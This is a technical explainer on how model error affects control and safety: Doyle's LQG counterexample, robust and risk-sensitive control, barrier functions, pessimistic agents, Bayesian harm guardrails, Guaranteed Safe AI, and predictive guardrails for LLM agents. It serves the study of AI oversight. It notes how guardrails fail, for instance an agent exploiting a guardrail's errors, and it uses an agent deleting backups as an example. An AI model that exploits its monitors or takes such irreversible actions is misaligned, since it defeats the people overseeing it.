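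The lemma assumes the worst case, in which the errors all push in the same direction, and it uses the largest error the model makes anywhere, including in states the agent never visits. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a second version that uses the model's error on its training data, plus a term for how far the new policy departs from the one that collected the data. The extra term matters because planning tends to lead the agent away from situations covered by that data. A planner searches for actions with high predicted value, and some actions have high predicted value only because the model is wrong about them. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) reports that researchers call this "hallucinating value".

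*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) measured how errors build up in learned models that predict many steps ahead from their own predictions. Without layer normalisation, which keeps the values inside a neural network at a steady scale, errors exploded in 16 of 18 set-ups. Adding it consistently prevented the explosion, so part of the problem came from the design of the networks rather than from long horizons. Models trained on random behaviour stayed accurate when the test actions were also random, but not when the actions came from a better policy.

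A 10 percent error in the estimate of the boat's engine strength raises the cost by about 0.15 percent, however long the boat stays out. In a process with a trap, a 1 percent error can halve the reward. An agent that deletes backups faces a trap, so the quadratic results for linear systems don't cover it.

### Doyle's counterexample

Even a linear system can be fragile when the agent can't observe all of it. When the agent can, the linear-quadratic regulator is guaranteed to tolerate some model error. *Guaranteed Stability Margins for Decentralized Linear Quadratic Regulators* (2023) restates the classical result that, in continuous time, the system stays stable whenever the engine's true strength is more than half its believed strength, with no upper limit. The engine's response could instead lag by up to 60 degrees, a sixth of a cycle. Engineers call these allowances the *gain margin* and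 the *phase margin*. The guarantees are generally weaker in discrete time, which is why the boat had an upper limit of 3.24.

Adding an estimator doesn't always reduce the margin. With the noisy receiver from the previous section and both gains at 0.618, the boat tolerates any engine strength between 0 and 6, because the filter makes its responses gentler. But *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) shows that no margin holds for every LQG design.

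Doyle's example has two quantities, x₁ and x₂, which both grow if nothing checks them. In continuous time, their rates of change are

rate of x₁ = x₁ + x₂ + w

rate of x₂ = x₂ + b u + w.

The same gust w hits both quantities, the engine acts only on x₂, and the sensor reads only x₁, with noise of intensity 1. The agent believes that b is 1. It pays a penalty of q(x₁ + x₂)² + u², and the gusts have intensity W. *no gain margins lqg* (2017) works through the algebra. The best controller pushes with u = −k(x̂₁ + x̂₂), and the best filter corrects both estimates by f times the surprise in the reading, where

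k = 2 + √(4 + q) and f = 2 + √(4 + W).

If the agent could see x₁ and x₂, the system would be stable for any b above 2/k. Since k is always more than 4, the engine could have half its believed strength or a thousand times as much. With the filter in place, stability requires two expressions to be positive, among other conditions:

k + f − 4 + 2(b − 1)kf > 0 and 1 + (1 − b)kf > 0.

The second expression means that the system is unstable with any engine stronger than 1 + 1/(kf). When q and W are both 1, the gains are 4.24, and the true strength has to lie between 0.92 and 1.06. When q and W are both 60, the gains are 10, and an engine 1 percent too strong makes the system unstable. At gains of 10,000, the engine can be too strong by at most one part in a hundred million.

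To see why, suppose that q and W are 1 and that a steady push of 1 unit, which the model doesn't include, acts on x₂. The filter misattributes the effect, and the system settles only when the controller is pushing with about 18 units in the same direction. Now suppose the engine is 5.6 percent too strong. When the controller commands 18 units, the engine adds about 1 unit more, which is just enough to make the controller command 18 units again. The error sustains itself, and with a slightly stronger engine it grows.

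In this example, caring more about the result makes the agent more fragile, because a larger q raises k and narrows the margin. Preparing for stronger gusts has the same effect, because it raises f. Engineers at the time often made both changes hoping to make a design less sensitive.

Doyle's counterexample is consistent with the result of Mania and colleagues, because the error their result tolerates depends on the system and becomes tiny for systems like this one. The counterexample shows that an engineer can't rely on any tolerance without checking the particular design. The problem also arises in controllers designed for real equipment. *Robust Bilinear-Noise-Optimal Control for Gravitational-Wave Detectors* (2026) compares LQG controllers for the LIGO detectors with one that engineers tuned by hand. Every LQG controller that beat the hand-tuned one on both measures of performance had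 a poor phase margin.

One might hope that a learning agent could escape by collecting more data. Lee, Tsiamis and colleagues (2026), in *The Fragility of Learning LQG Controllers*, show how much it would need. They prove a lower bound on the extra cost that holds for any method of turning a data set into a stabilising linear controller, so giving the controller a longer memory of past readings doesn't get around it. With a single unknown constant and N runs of data, the bound comes to roughly

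curvature / (2 × N × information per run),

where the curvature says how sharply the cost rises when the agent gets the constant wrong. Fragile designs can have a very high curvature, and for variants of Doyle's example the data requirement becomes correspondingly large. Lee and colleagues conclude that experiments should concentrate on the constants that matter most to the task. Since the curvature comes from the cost function, the people who collect the data need to know the objective.

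### Designing the estimator for the task

Doyle suggested deliberately making the filter less accurate so that the agent is safer when it is wrong about its engine. In his example with q at 1, suppose the designer computes the filter using a deliberately false assumption that gusts enter only through the engine and have an intensity of a million. The filter's two gains rise from 4.24 each to about 47 and 1,046, so it follows the sensor closely and relies much less on its own prediction of what the engine did. The system now tolerates engine strengths from 0.52 to 6.05, but the estimate is no longer the best available because it picks up more of the sensor's noise.

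*H-infinity control* does this systematically. Instead of minimising the average cost, an H-infinity controller limits the damage from the worst disturbance, by keeping the size of the resulting error below γ times the size of the disturbance, whatever form the disturbance takes. (This γ is a limit on amplification and has nothing to do with the discount above.)

The method covers model error because a wrong model acts like a disturbance. If the boat's engine has strength b but the agent believes the strength is 1, then when the agent commands a push u, the boat receives an unexpected extra push of (b − 1)u. With full sight and a gain of 0.618, a disturbance of size 1 causes pushes of size at most 1. As long as b − 1 is between −1 and 1, the extra push is smaller than the push that caused it, and the effect dies away. This guarantees stability for strengths between 0 and 2. The true upper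 limit is 3.24, but the guarantee also covers errors that vary over time or arrive late.

Doyle, Glover, Khargonekar and Francis (1989), in *State-Space Solutions to Standard H2 and H∞ Control Problems*, found simple formulas for these controllers. As in LQG, there is one Riccati equation for control and one for estimation. But a suitable controller exists only if both equations have suitable solutions and the largest eigenvalue of the product of those solutions is below γ². Two teams could therefore each solve their own equation and still fail to produce a working controller together. The estimator also estimates the control input that the worst-case controller would apply if it could see everything, rather than the state itself. As γ grows and the designer asks for less protection, the controller approaches the LQG design, in which control and estimation can be designed separately.

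Adding an H-infinity limit to the LQG design for the gravitational-wave detectors improved its poor margins. Such a limit somewhat reduces average performance when the model is right.

### When the best estimate depends on the objective

David Jacobson introduced *risk-sensitive control* in 1973, and Peter Whittle later extended it to noisy measurements. The agent minimises the average of exp(½θC), where C is its total cost and a positive θ gives extra weight to bad outcomes. This objective changes what the agent should use as its estimate.

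An ordinary LQG agent can ignore costs it has already paid, because they add the same average amount to every option. Under the exponential, past costs multiply the future ones. If the agent never saw its position exactly, it doesn't know how large those past costs were, and they were larger if the boat was further from the mark. To choose the next push correctly, it has to weight each possible position x by its probability times exp(½θqx²). If the ordinary estimate is x̂ with variance s, this moves the estimate to

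x̂ / (1 − θqs).

*Risk-Sensitive Optimal Control of Quantum Systems* states that "the filter depends on the cost function". Suppose the readings put the boat 1 metre from the mark with a variance of 0.5, and θ is 0.2. With q at 1, the estimate becomes 1.11 metres. If the owner cares twice as much about position, doubling q to 2, the same readings give 1.25 metres. When q reaches 10, the formula no longer gives an estimate, because the average of the exponential is infinite whatever the agent does.

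In other ways of limiting risk, the controller's design depends on the estimator's, but not the reverse. In *Linear Quadratic Control with Risk Constraints* (2021), the agent keeps the average cost low and limits how much the cost can vary. A separate team could design its estimator, which is the usual one. But the controller's gain depends on the noise and on the quality of the estimates, so the control team would have to wait for the estimation team.

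This kind of caution protects only against the dangers it was designed for. When the agent observes the state fully, with all constants at 1 and θ at 0.2, the boat's risk-sensitive gain is 0.725 instead of 0.618. The higher gain increases the loss by 2 percent if the model is right and reduces it by about 3 percent if the engine has half its believed strength. But it also lowers the maximum engine strength the boat can tolerate from 3.24 to 2.76. At a strength of 3, the ordinary agent incurs a high loss, while the cautious one can no longer control the boat. Pushing harder is a sensible precaution against bad gusts, but not against an engine that is too strong. No fixed gain can handle both a normal propeller and a reversed one, since any push that helps with one does harm with the other.

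Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematics of AI alignment, came to a similar conclusion about agents whose hypotheses describe the world only in part. In her proposal, a *fuzzy belief* φ gives each possible environment μ a degree of plausibility between 0 and 1, and the agent rates a policy by

1 + minimum over μ of [ expected utility in μ − φ(μ) ].

This is a worst case with a penalty for implausible environments, much like the rule of Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues for an agent that doubts its whole list of models. To update φ after an observation, the agent has to consider what would have happened if it had observed something else, and it uses the worst-case environment to fill that in. The utility function affects which environment is worst, so, as Kosoy remarked, the update rule depends on the utility function and in some sense on the policy too. A designer would therefore have to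 know what such an agent values before building the part that forms its beliefs.

The risk-sensitive boat's estimate moves away from the mark, towards the position its owner least wants. Such an agent therefore isn't using motivated reasoning, which would mean reading the evidence in favour of what it already wanted to do.

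## Keeping a hard safety limit when the estimate is wrong

The results so far show that a small model error adds little to the average cost. Avoiding a quay wall requires a stricter standard, because even one collision is too many. Suppose the wall is again 3 metres east of the mark, and the agent sees its position perfectly but its engine is half as strong as it believes. Compared with the best controller for that engine, the average quadratic cost is only about 3 percent higher, but the share of steps on which the boat would be past the wall rises from 0.9 percent to 1.5 percent.

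No controller can bring that share to zero while the gusts are Gaussian, because a Gaussian gust has no maximum size. A designer can guarantee that an agent never crosses a limit only if the errors and disturbances have a known maximum.

### A margin for errors in the estimate

Write the limit as h(x) ≥ 0, where x is the true state. For the wall, h(x) = 3 − x, which is the distance left. The agent knows only its estimate x̂, which is off by at most e. If h changes by at most L for each unit of change in the state, then

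h(x) ≥ h(x̂) − L e.

So an agent that keeps h(x̂) at or above L e also keeps h(x) at or above zero. If the boat's receiver is never off by more than half a metre, the agent keeps its estimated position at least half a metre short of the wall. This works for every error up to e, so the agent doesn't need to know the actual error.

Now take a car that approaches a stopped lorry and can slow down by 5 metres per second every second. At speed v it needs v²/10 metres to stop, so h is the distance to the lorry minus v²/10. Its sensors may be off by up to 0.5 metres and 0.5 metres per second. In the worst case the lorry is closer than it seems and the car is faster than it seems:

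| Estimated speed (m/s) | Stopping distance (m) | Extra margin (m) | Estimated distance at which to brake (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.5 | 1.03 | 3.53 |
| 10 | 10 | 1.53 | 11.53 |
| 20 | 40 | 2.53 | 42.53 |
| 30 | 90 | 3.53 | 93.53 |

The car needs a larger margin at higher speed, even with the same sensors, because the same error in speed then changes the stopping distance more. A designer who wants a single L for all speeds must use the largest, so the car keeps a margin of about 3.5 metres even when it is moving very slowly. A margin can also rule out every estimated position, as it does when the boat has walls 3 metres away on both sides and a receiver that may be off by 4 metres.

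The margin covers errors about the present state, but not errors about how the car works. On a wet road the brakes may slow the car by only 4 metres per second every second. A car travelling at 10 metres per second that starts braking 11.53 metres from the lorry then hits it at 2.8 metres per second, even if its sensors are perfect, because h itself is wrong.

### Control barrier functions

A margin tells the agent which states are acceptable, but it still has to choose actions that keep it in them. Control engineers often do this with a *control barrier function*, which is a function h for which some available action always satisfies

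rate of change of h ≥ −α h.

The agent may approach the limit, but only at a speed that falls to zero as it gets there. Suppose the water is calm, the agent sets the boat's speed directly, and α is 1 per second. The boat may then head for the wall at up to 2 metres per second when it is 2 metres away, and at up to 10 centimetres per second when it is 10 centimetres away. Engineers usually build this as a filter. An ordinary controller proposes an action, and the filter replaces it with the nearest action that meets the condition.

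If the receiver places the boat half a metre too far west, the filter fails. At the wall it still allows half a metre per second towards the wall. Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, add a margin to the condition itself. With an estimate that is off by at most ε, the action u has to satisfy

rate of change of h at the estimate − ε (L₁ + L₂ + L₃ |u|) ≥ −α h(x̂).

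The three constants limit how quickly three quantities can change from one state to a neighbouring one: the drift of h when the agent does nothing (L₁), the allowance α h (L₂), and the effect of a unit of action (L₃). Since L₃ multiplies the size of the action, more forceful actions need more margin. For the boat, only L₂ matters, and the rule limits its speed to 2.5 − x̂, which stops it in time.

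Dean and colleagues tested this on a simulated Segway, a two-wheeled vehicle that has to balance. With a constant error of 0.2 in the measured tilt, the vehicle left its safe range under the standard filter but stayed within it under the robust filter. The result was the same when a model trained on 800 labelled camera images estimated the tilt. The largest error in that run was 0.201, slightly above the 0.2 bound used in the robust filter, so the safety guarantee did not strictly apply, even though the vehicle stayed safe.

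The hardest assumption to meet is a known bound on the error in every state. Machine-learning research mostly studies average error. Dean and colleagues work out how many training images the designer needs near each state, and the number is highest where the safety limit leaves the least room for error. The people who collect the images therefore need to know the limit.

Newer work ties estimation and safety together in other ways. *Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) handles actions of limited strength by predicting the path a backup controller would take. It subtracts an error bound from h along that path, so that if the estimated state is safe, the true state is too. Mousavi, Mestres and Ames (2026), in *Functional Observers for Output-Feedback Safety with High-Order Control Barrier Functions*, study linear systems in which the action affects h only indirectly, as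 brakes affect distance by way of speed. For a car at distance d and speed v, such a rule has the form

braking ≥ (k₁ + k₂) v − k₁k₂ d,

where the designer chooses the gains k₁ and k₂. The estimator only has to supply the one combination on the right, but the gains determine which combination that is. An engineer can't design it without knowing how the safety rule works.

### When a good controller and a good estimator fail together

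In a linear system, a stable controller joined to a stable estimator is always stable. In a nonlinear system the combination can fail even if the estimate converges to the truth. Suppose that a current pushes a vehicle off course with a force proportional to the current's speed and to the square of the vehicle's offset x. The controller cancels this push using its estimate of the current's speed, which leaves

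rate of x = −x + x² × (error in the estimated speed).

With a perfect estimate, x shrinks steadily to zero. Suppose instead that the estimator calculates the speed from readings of a drifting buoy's position. It starts with the right speed but a position that is wrong by 0.1, and corrects itself at rate k. As it corrects the position, the error in its speed estimate climbs to about 0.037k before dying away, an effect engineers call *peaking*.

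With k = 1, the vehicle recovers from any starting offset below 40. With k = 10 the limit is 12.1, and with k = 100 it is 10.2. From beyond these limits, x grows to infinity in a finite time. A faster estimator converges sooner but peaks higher, and here the peak does more harm. Engineers usually cap the controller's output so that it can't act on the full peak. This generally works for starting points within a chosen range, though not for all starting points at once.

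In 1995, Randy Freeman constructed a nonlinear system that a controller can bring to rest from any starting point if it measures the state exactly. But arbitrarily small measurement errors can drive the system away without limit from some starting points, under any fixed rule that maps the measured state to an action. Adding a safety margin only helps if a single action is safe in every state the agent might be in, and Freeman's system shows that good control with exact measurements doesn't guarantee that such an action exists.

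### Planning against the worst model in a set

On the wet road, the designer needs a margin on the model. If she knows that the brakes can slow the car by at least 4 metres per second every second, she can plan for 4. A *robust Markov decision process* applies the same idea to decisions over many steps. The agent has a set of possible transition probabilities for each state and action, and it chooses the policy with the best worst-case result over that set. This is similar to H-infinity control, except that the designer specifies the set of models directly.

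Suppose a robot can choose between two jobs. The risky job earns a reward of 1 per step but carries some chance per step of a permanent breakdown, while the safe job earns 0.4 per step. The robot looks about 100 steps ahead, so the safe job is worth 40. The risky job is worth 50 if the chance of a breakdown is 1 percent, 34 if it is 2 percent and 17 if it is 5 percent. A robot that allows for any chance up to 2 percent takes the safe job. If the real chance is 1 percent, it gets 10 less than it would have from the risky job. A robot that allows only for chances up to 1 percent takes the risky job and expects at least 50. If the real chance is 5 percent, it gets 17.

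The guarantee covers only the models in the set. The designer has to choose the set, and the larger it is, the more safe work the agent turns down.

Garud Iyengar published this approach in 2005, as did Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui separately. Cohen and Hutter object in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) that the approach assumes approximately correct probabilities for every state. To learn those probabilities, an agent would have to visit every state, including the disasters it is supposed to avoid.

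### The pessimistic agent

Cohen and Hutter build the set from the agent's beliefs. Their agent starts with a very large list of world models, gives each a prior probability, and updates these by Bayes' rule. At each step it takes the most probable models until they cover a share β of its belief, say 95 percent, and picks the policy whose worst case across those models is best. Because the agent avoids trying anything new, it can hand a decision to a mentor, who may be a person. It tends to do this when the mentor seems likely to do much better than the agent's worst case, and always does when that worst case is zero.

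The main guarantee concerns *unprecedented events*, which are things that have never happened before. For any such event E in a broad class, the probability that the agent never causes E for the first time is at least

1 − (1 − β) / (c w),

where w is the prior probability of the true model. To see where c comes from, imagine a twin of the true model that makes the same predictions until E happens and then predicts zero reward forever. No data can tell the two apart before E happens, so the twin's probability always stays at the same fraction c of the true model's. If β is high enough, the agent's set includes the twin. An action that causes E then has a worst case of zero, so the agent picks something else or asks the mentor. The designers don't have to describe E, or even think of it.

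The required pessimism can be extreme. If w and c are each one in a thousand, a 99 percent guarantee requires a β of 99.999999 percent. Cohen and Hutter reply that the mentor could act alone for a long time first, which would raise w, the probability of the true model, before the agent takes over. Even if w came close to 1, β would still have to be 99.999 percent, because watching the mentor doesn't change c.

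The guarantee applies to unprecedented events whether they are good or bad, so the agent also won't make an unprecedented discovery on its own. Still, in the long run the agent does at least as well as the mentor and asks for help less and less often. In one example, the mentor picks heads or tails at random although heads gives twice the reward, and the agent learns to pick heads more often.

All of this requires the agent's list to include the true world. Cohen and Hutter argue that this assumption is harmless if the list contains all computable models, but an agent with such a list can't carry out the calculation. An agent small enough to build has the problem that Demski and Garrabrant described. The paper offers no practical algorithm for a powerful agent. Cohen later helped adapt its mathematics to a guardrail, a separate check that blocks an agent's dangerous actions.

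### Bayesian bounds on harm

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) describes a guardrail that uses the highest forecast of harm among the reasonably plausible theories of the world. It assumes that one of the theories being considered is right, but not which one. The average forecast may be too low if most of the other theories predict less harm than the right one. The highest forecast across all the theories can't be too low, but it may come from an absurd theory, so the guardrail leaves out the implausible ones.

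One agent in the backups example gave only 6 percent weight to the true chance of harm, and its average was barely above the threshold. The guardrail would report the true chance, 0.01, if it counted the theory with 6 percent weight as plausible.

A theory counts as plausible if its probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of that theory and all likelier ones. If α is less than δ times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the guardrail never underestimates the risk, however long it runs. For example, if that prior is one in a thousand and δ is 1 percent, α must be below one in a hundred thousand.

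The true theory again has to be on the list, or the guardrail can be as wrong as the agent. For the agent that considered no chance of harm above 0.0008, the guardrail's estimate would be at most 0.0008, although the true chance is 0.01.

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails in a game in which an agent chooses among ten slot machines for up to 25 turns and dies if a payout is too high. With a very small α, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely died but earned little. With α close to 1, it rejected few actions and the agent died often. In between, it did about as well as a guardrail that used the plain average. The agent also died often under a guardrail that used the true theory and allowed any action with up to a 10 percent chance of death. Taking a 10 percent risk 25 times gives a 93 percent chance of death, so limiting the risk of each action can still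 leave the total risk high.

The paper lists excessive caution and the difficulty of computing the probabilities as open problems. It suggests using a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour to address the excessive caution, and training a neural network to approximate the probabilities. But the network makes errors of its own, and an agent might learn to exploit them.

In July 2026, LawZero, the nonprofit where Yoshua Bengio directs research, published a successor, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026). It describes a predictor that estimates the probability of harm, has no goals of its own, and is never rewarded in training for the effects of its answers. Bengio and colleagues prove that, under stated assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a predictor that systematically hides danger. One objection is that exact Bayesian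 reasoning is intractable, so the predictor will only approximate it. They reply that approximation calls for caution but doesn't give the predictor a reason to steer events.

This guarantee does not solve the problem of a wrong model. It compares the predictor with the best conclusion from the available data rather than with the truth, and it does not cover honest mistakes caused by too little data. If the data contain no evidence of a hazard, an honest predictor will miss it. The method also depends on sorting training text into facts and mere claims, for which the paper gives requirements but no finished algorithm. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions, and says that the paper proposes experiments to test them. Critics of the project doubt that it can keep up with the leading AI companies.

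### Guaranteed Safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a broader framework with three parts. A world model describes how the AI's outputs affect the world, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the AI meets the specification or puts an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't. The proof holds relative to the world model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy proved safe for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With an ε of one in a thousand, this lower bound is 37 percent over a thousand steps. Raising it to 99 percent over the same number of steps requires an ε of about one in a hundred thousand.

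Dalrymple and colleagues give three replies to the objection that the world is too complicated to model this well. First, the model can include its own uncertainty, which weakens the guarantee by the right amount. Second, an AI that can reliably carry out complicated, dangerous plans would show that accurate models are possible. Third, every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit.

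The reply about dangerous plans is the weakest. An agent can succeed with a poor model if it gets feedback, as the boat did with an engine half as strong as expected. An agent's success therefore doesn't prove that anyone can write down a model accurate enough for a verifier. The reply about uncertainty works for doubts that the modellers thought to include. Making assumptions explicit does help, because people can then check them, even while the system is running. In a self-driving car, for example, monitors would check whether the model's assumptions still hold and switch to a fallback action if they don't. A fallback works for a car that can pull over, but it can't restore backups that an agent has already deleted.

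The framework also gives up some usefulness. Nobody can build a model of people that is both accurate and understandable, so the framework's proposed solution is to give the verifier a set of possible human behaviours and require safety for all of them. As with the robot's two jobs, a wider set rules out more actions that would have been harmless.

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds the largest test of these ideas, a programme called Safeguarded AI. In November 2025 it cancelled an £18 million plan to train specialised AI for the work and moved the money to tools for mathematical modelling and proof. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) quotes Dalrymple, then the programme's director, as expecting general AI models to gain many of the necessary skills anyway. In May 2026 his successor, Nora Ammann, wrote in *Safeguarded AI* that countries had become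 less likely to agree in time to deploy powerful AI only behind such checks. The programme, which ends in 2027, now starts with cybersecurity.

This is a sensible place to start because the world model for software can consist largely of its possible inputs and what an attacker can do. Ammann points to an American military programme in which software with proofs of correctness withstood sustained attacks by testers, including on a manned helicopter. That is good evidence for proofs about software, but an agent that deals with people and businesses needs a much larger world model.

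### Guardrails that predict consequences

Some developers already use a language model as the world model. Before an agent acts, this model predicts the action's outcome, and a guardrail blocks actions that look dangerous. This method offers no mathematical guarantee, but researchers can measure how well it works. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested it with four AI models on office-style computer tasks and simulated household tasks.

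On the computer tasks, blocking improved the safety score for all four models by 3 to 10 points out of 100, but required about six times as much text processing. On the household tasks, the share that agents completed with confirmed safety rose from 20 to 33 percent for one model, fell by less than 2 points for two others, and fell by more for the fourth. In a separate test on recorded tasks, several models missed many more of the dangers that lay beyond the next action.

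Zhao and colleagues also checked whether the improvement came from the content of the predictions. When they inverted the predictions for one model on the computer tasks, the safety score rose from 85 to 90, but the task completion score fell from 82 to 14. An agent that gets almost nothing done breaks few rules, so a high safety score alone doesn't show that a guardrail's world model is any good. They then replaced the predictions with real trials of each action in an isolated copy of the environment. The safety score was 85, no higher than with the original predictions, because an agent could pass the check on one action and break a rule later in the task.

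## When actions change what will later be known

As long as the agent's model of its boat is correct and complete, no push changes how accurately it will later know its position. This stops being true when the agent doesn't know how strong its engine is. It can only find out by pushing, and a hard push reveals more than a gentle one.

Alexander Feldbaum, a Soviet control engineer, worked out the theory of such problems in papers from 1960 and 1961. Bar-Shalom and Tse explain his terms in *Caution, Probing, and the Value of Information* (1976). An action has a *dual effect* if it changes both the state of the world and what the agent can later estimate. *Dual control* means choosing actions for both effects together.

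### One push with an unknown engine

Let the boat move by

x(t+1) = x(t) + b u(t) + w(t),

where the gust w has variance 1 and the agent sees its position x exactly. The boat is 1 metre from the mark. The agent's belief about the engine strength b follows a bell curve with mean 0.5 and variance 1, so it gives a 31 percent chance to the propeller being on backwards. Before the gust, the expected squared offset after a push u is

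(1 + 0.5u)² + u².

The first term is what would be left if b were exactly 0.5. The second comes from not knowing b, and it grows with the size of the push. The push also gives the agent information about b. In the formula that Wang and colleagues use, a push of u reduces the variance on b from P to P / (1 + P u²).

An agent that acts on its best guess pushes −2, which would bring the boat exactly to the mark if b were 0.5. Its expected squared offset is 4, four times what it would be if the agent did nothing. A cautious agent minimises the expected squared offset by pushing −0.4, which reduces it to 0.8. But after the push, the cautious agent's variance on b is still 0.86, compared with only 0.2 for the other agent.

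Whether that knowledge is worth its price depends on how long the task lasts. Suppose there is one more step, and the agent makes its last push as well as it can with what it then knows. From an offset x, with an estimate m and a variance P, that push leaves an expected x² P / (m² + P) before the gust. Averaging this over everything the agent might observe gives the last column:

| First push | Squared offset after one step, before the gust | Variance left on b | Total over two steps, with gusts |
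|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 4.60 |
| −0.4 | 0.8 | 0.86 | 4.38 |
| −0.67 | 0.89 | 0.69 | 4.28 |
| −2 | 4 | 0.2 | 6.97 |

The best first push is about −0.67. Compared with the cautious push, it increases the loss by 0.09 at the first step and reduces it by 0.19 at the second. Pushing harder to gain information is called *probing*.

The last row is calculated as if the agent that acts on its best guess becomes cautious at the second step, which makes that agent look better than it is. If it pushes −x/m again, its expected loss at the second step is infinite, because the push is enormous when its new estimate m is close to zero.

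### How caution can stop learning

The cautious push in this problem is

u = −m x / (m² + P).

When P is small, this is nearly the certainty-equivalent push, −x/m. When P is large compared with m², the cautious agent hardly pushes at all. A small push yields little information, so the estimate stays poor and may get worse, and the next push is even smaller (Åström, *Stochastic Control Theory and Some of Its Industrial Applications*, 1975). Control engineers call this the *turn-off phenomenon*. Åström and Björn Wittenmark observed it in 1970, and the following year Wittenmark and Jan Wieslander simulated cautious controllers on systems with slowly changing constants.

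Suppose the estimate has fallen to 0.05, the variance is 1 and the boat is 1 metre off. The cautious push is then −0.05, which lowers the variance to 0.9975. If the engine's strength also drifts, adding 0.01 to the variance at each step, the agent knows less after the push than before it. DTU Compute's lecture slides *Stochastic Adaptive Control* (2025) therefore recommend cautious control for systems whose constants hardly change and call it unsuitable for most others.

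The agent isn't safe while it waits, because gusts keep moving the boat. At 20 metres from the mark, the same cautious formula gives a push of about −1, which halves the variance, and the agent starts to learn again. But if its estimate is exactly zero, it doesn't push at any distance.

Bar-Shalom and Tse tested this extreme case. In their two-step problem, a constant outside force drives the system off target, and the agent's belief about b is centred on zero, so it has no idea which way its control works. Under four of the five approximate rules they compared, including certainty equivalence, the agent did nothing at the first step, learned nothing and had an average loss of 24.1. Under the fifth, their own, it made a large first push and the average loss was 18.7. The best possible first push, which they found by simulation, reduced the loss to 17.6. This push is as likely to hurt as to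 help, but that matters little because afterwards the agent knows which way to push.

Their rule splits the expected cost of an action into the cost if everything goes as estimated, a caution term that grows with the push, and a probing term that shrinks with it. Caution usually mattered more than probing, and in five of their seven cases the best first push was smaller than the certainty-equivalent one. Apart from the case with no known direction, their rule never came first among the approximations, and once it did worse than certainty equivalence.

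The probing term weights each future uncertainty by how much it will reduce the agent's performance on its objective. Two agents with the same beliefs but different values should therefore run different experiments.

Dual control also requires the agent to represent its uncertainty about b. If it assigns b a variance of zero, its best push is the certainty-equivalent one and no reading changes its estimate. If it assigns a variance of 0.01 around an estimate of 1, but the propeller is on backwards and b is actually −1, the squares of its pushes must add up to about 100 before its estimate reaches zero.

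### The theorem of 1974 and its error

Bar-Shalom and Tse (1974), in *Dual effect, certainty equivalence, and separation in stochastic control*, tried to establish exactly when an agent can ignore how its actions affect what it will later know. Their theorem assumes known linear dynamics, a quadratic cost, and disturbances that are independent of each other and of the sensor's errors, but it allows any kind of sensor. They held that certainty equivalence is then optimal for every choice of cost weights if and only if past actions don't affect the covariance of the estimation error (its variance, if there is only one variable).

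The theorem doesn't cover the boat with an unknown engine. An unknown b has to count as part of the state, and the dynamics then multiply b by the action, so they aren't linear. The theorem does cover a known boat with a sensor whose accuracy varies. If the receiver works better near the shore, for example, the agent's course affects how well it will know its position. *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference* (2026) studies this kind of sensor and points out that there is a dual effect whenever the action affects the covariance, for whatever reason.

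The "if" half of the theorem stands, but the "only if" half is wrong. *Dual Effect, Certainty Equivalence and Separation Revisited* (Derpich and Yüksel, 2022) identified the error nearly fifty years later. In its counterexample, the sensor gives no reading at the first step, and at the second shows only which side of the mark the boat is on. The boat is equally likely to start on either side, so the certainty-equivalent agent doesn't push. If it pushed east, it would expect the reading "east" and learn less from getting it. When the boat's starting position and the gust both have variance 1 and offsets carry over in full, the average variance after the second reading is 0.73 with no push and 0.94 after a push of 1 metre. Pushes affect what the agent will know, but the certainty-equivalent choice, not pushing, also happens to be the most informative.

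Derpich and Yüksel show that certainty equivalence holds under a weaker condition. The estimation errors only need to stay the same across some set of policies that includes both the optimal policy and the certainty-equivalent one. For example, the boat's receiver might be exact within a certain distance of the mark and noisy beyond it. The agent could make its own readings noisier by driving the boat far out, so the original condition fails. But if the gusts are bounded and good control never lets the boat get that far, certainty equivalence still holds.

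Wang and colleagues describe another way a dual effect can be harmless. Suppose the agent's expected future cost is m² + P. An informative push lowers P, but it also makes the next estimate m more variable, which raises the average of m² by exactly as much as P falls. The agent is better informed, but its expected future cost stays the same, so it gains nothing from the information. For one unknown constant, they prove that this happens at every belief if and only if the future cost satisfies the heat equation, which describes how warmth spreads along a rod. The boat's future cost contains the fraction P / (m² + P) and doesn't satisfy this equation.

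### Why exact dual control is out of reach

That fraction is also why the two-step totals needed numerical integration. With three steps left, the agent has to find its best last push for every possible x, m and P, average over what it might observe, find the best push before that, and average again. *Analysis of Approximations to Dual Control* (Lindoff, Holst and Wittenmark, 1999) traces the difficulty to this alternation between minimising and averaging, which leaves no manageable formula. Wang and colleagues note that the recursion generally has no closed form, even with a single unknown constant and nothing else that changes.

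A computer can work through a table instead. In the easy case, where the agent's belief is always a bell curve, the table for the unknown engine covers three numbers. With 100 values for each, it has a million entries. Two unknown constants take six numbers, because the agent also has to track how its errors about them are related, and that makes a trillion entries. Five unknown constants take 21 numbers and 10⁴² entries. In 1975 Åström put the practical limit at one constant, or two at most. Faster computers have not raised that limit much, because each added number multiplies the work by a hundred.

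Engineers therefore use approximations. The crudest is to ignore the dual effect and let the controller learn from the system's ordinary disturbances. This works surprisingly often. Åström reports certainty-equivalent controllers running paper machines, an ore crusher and a supertanker's autopilot, though he warns of trouble where b can change sign.

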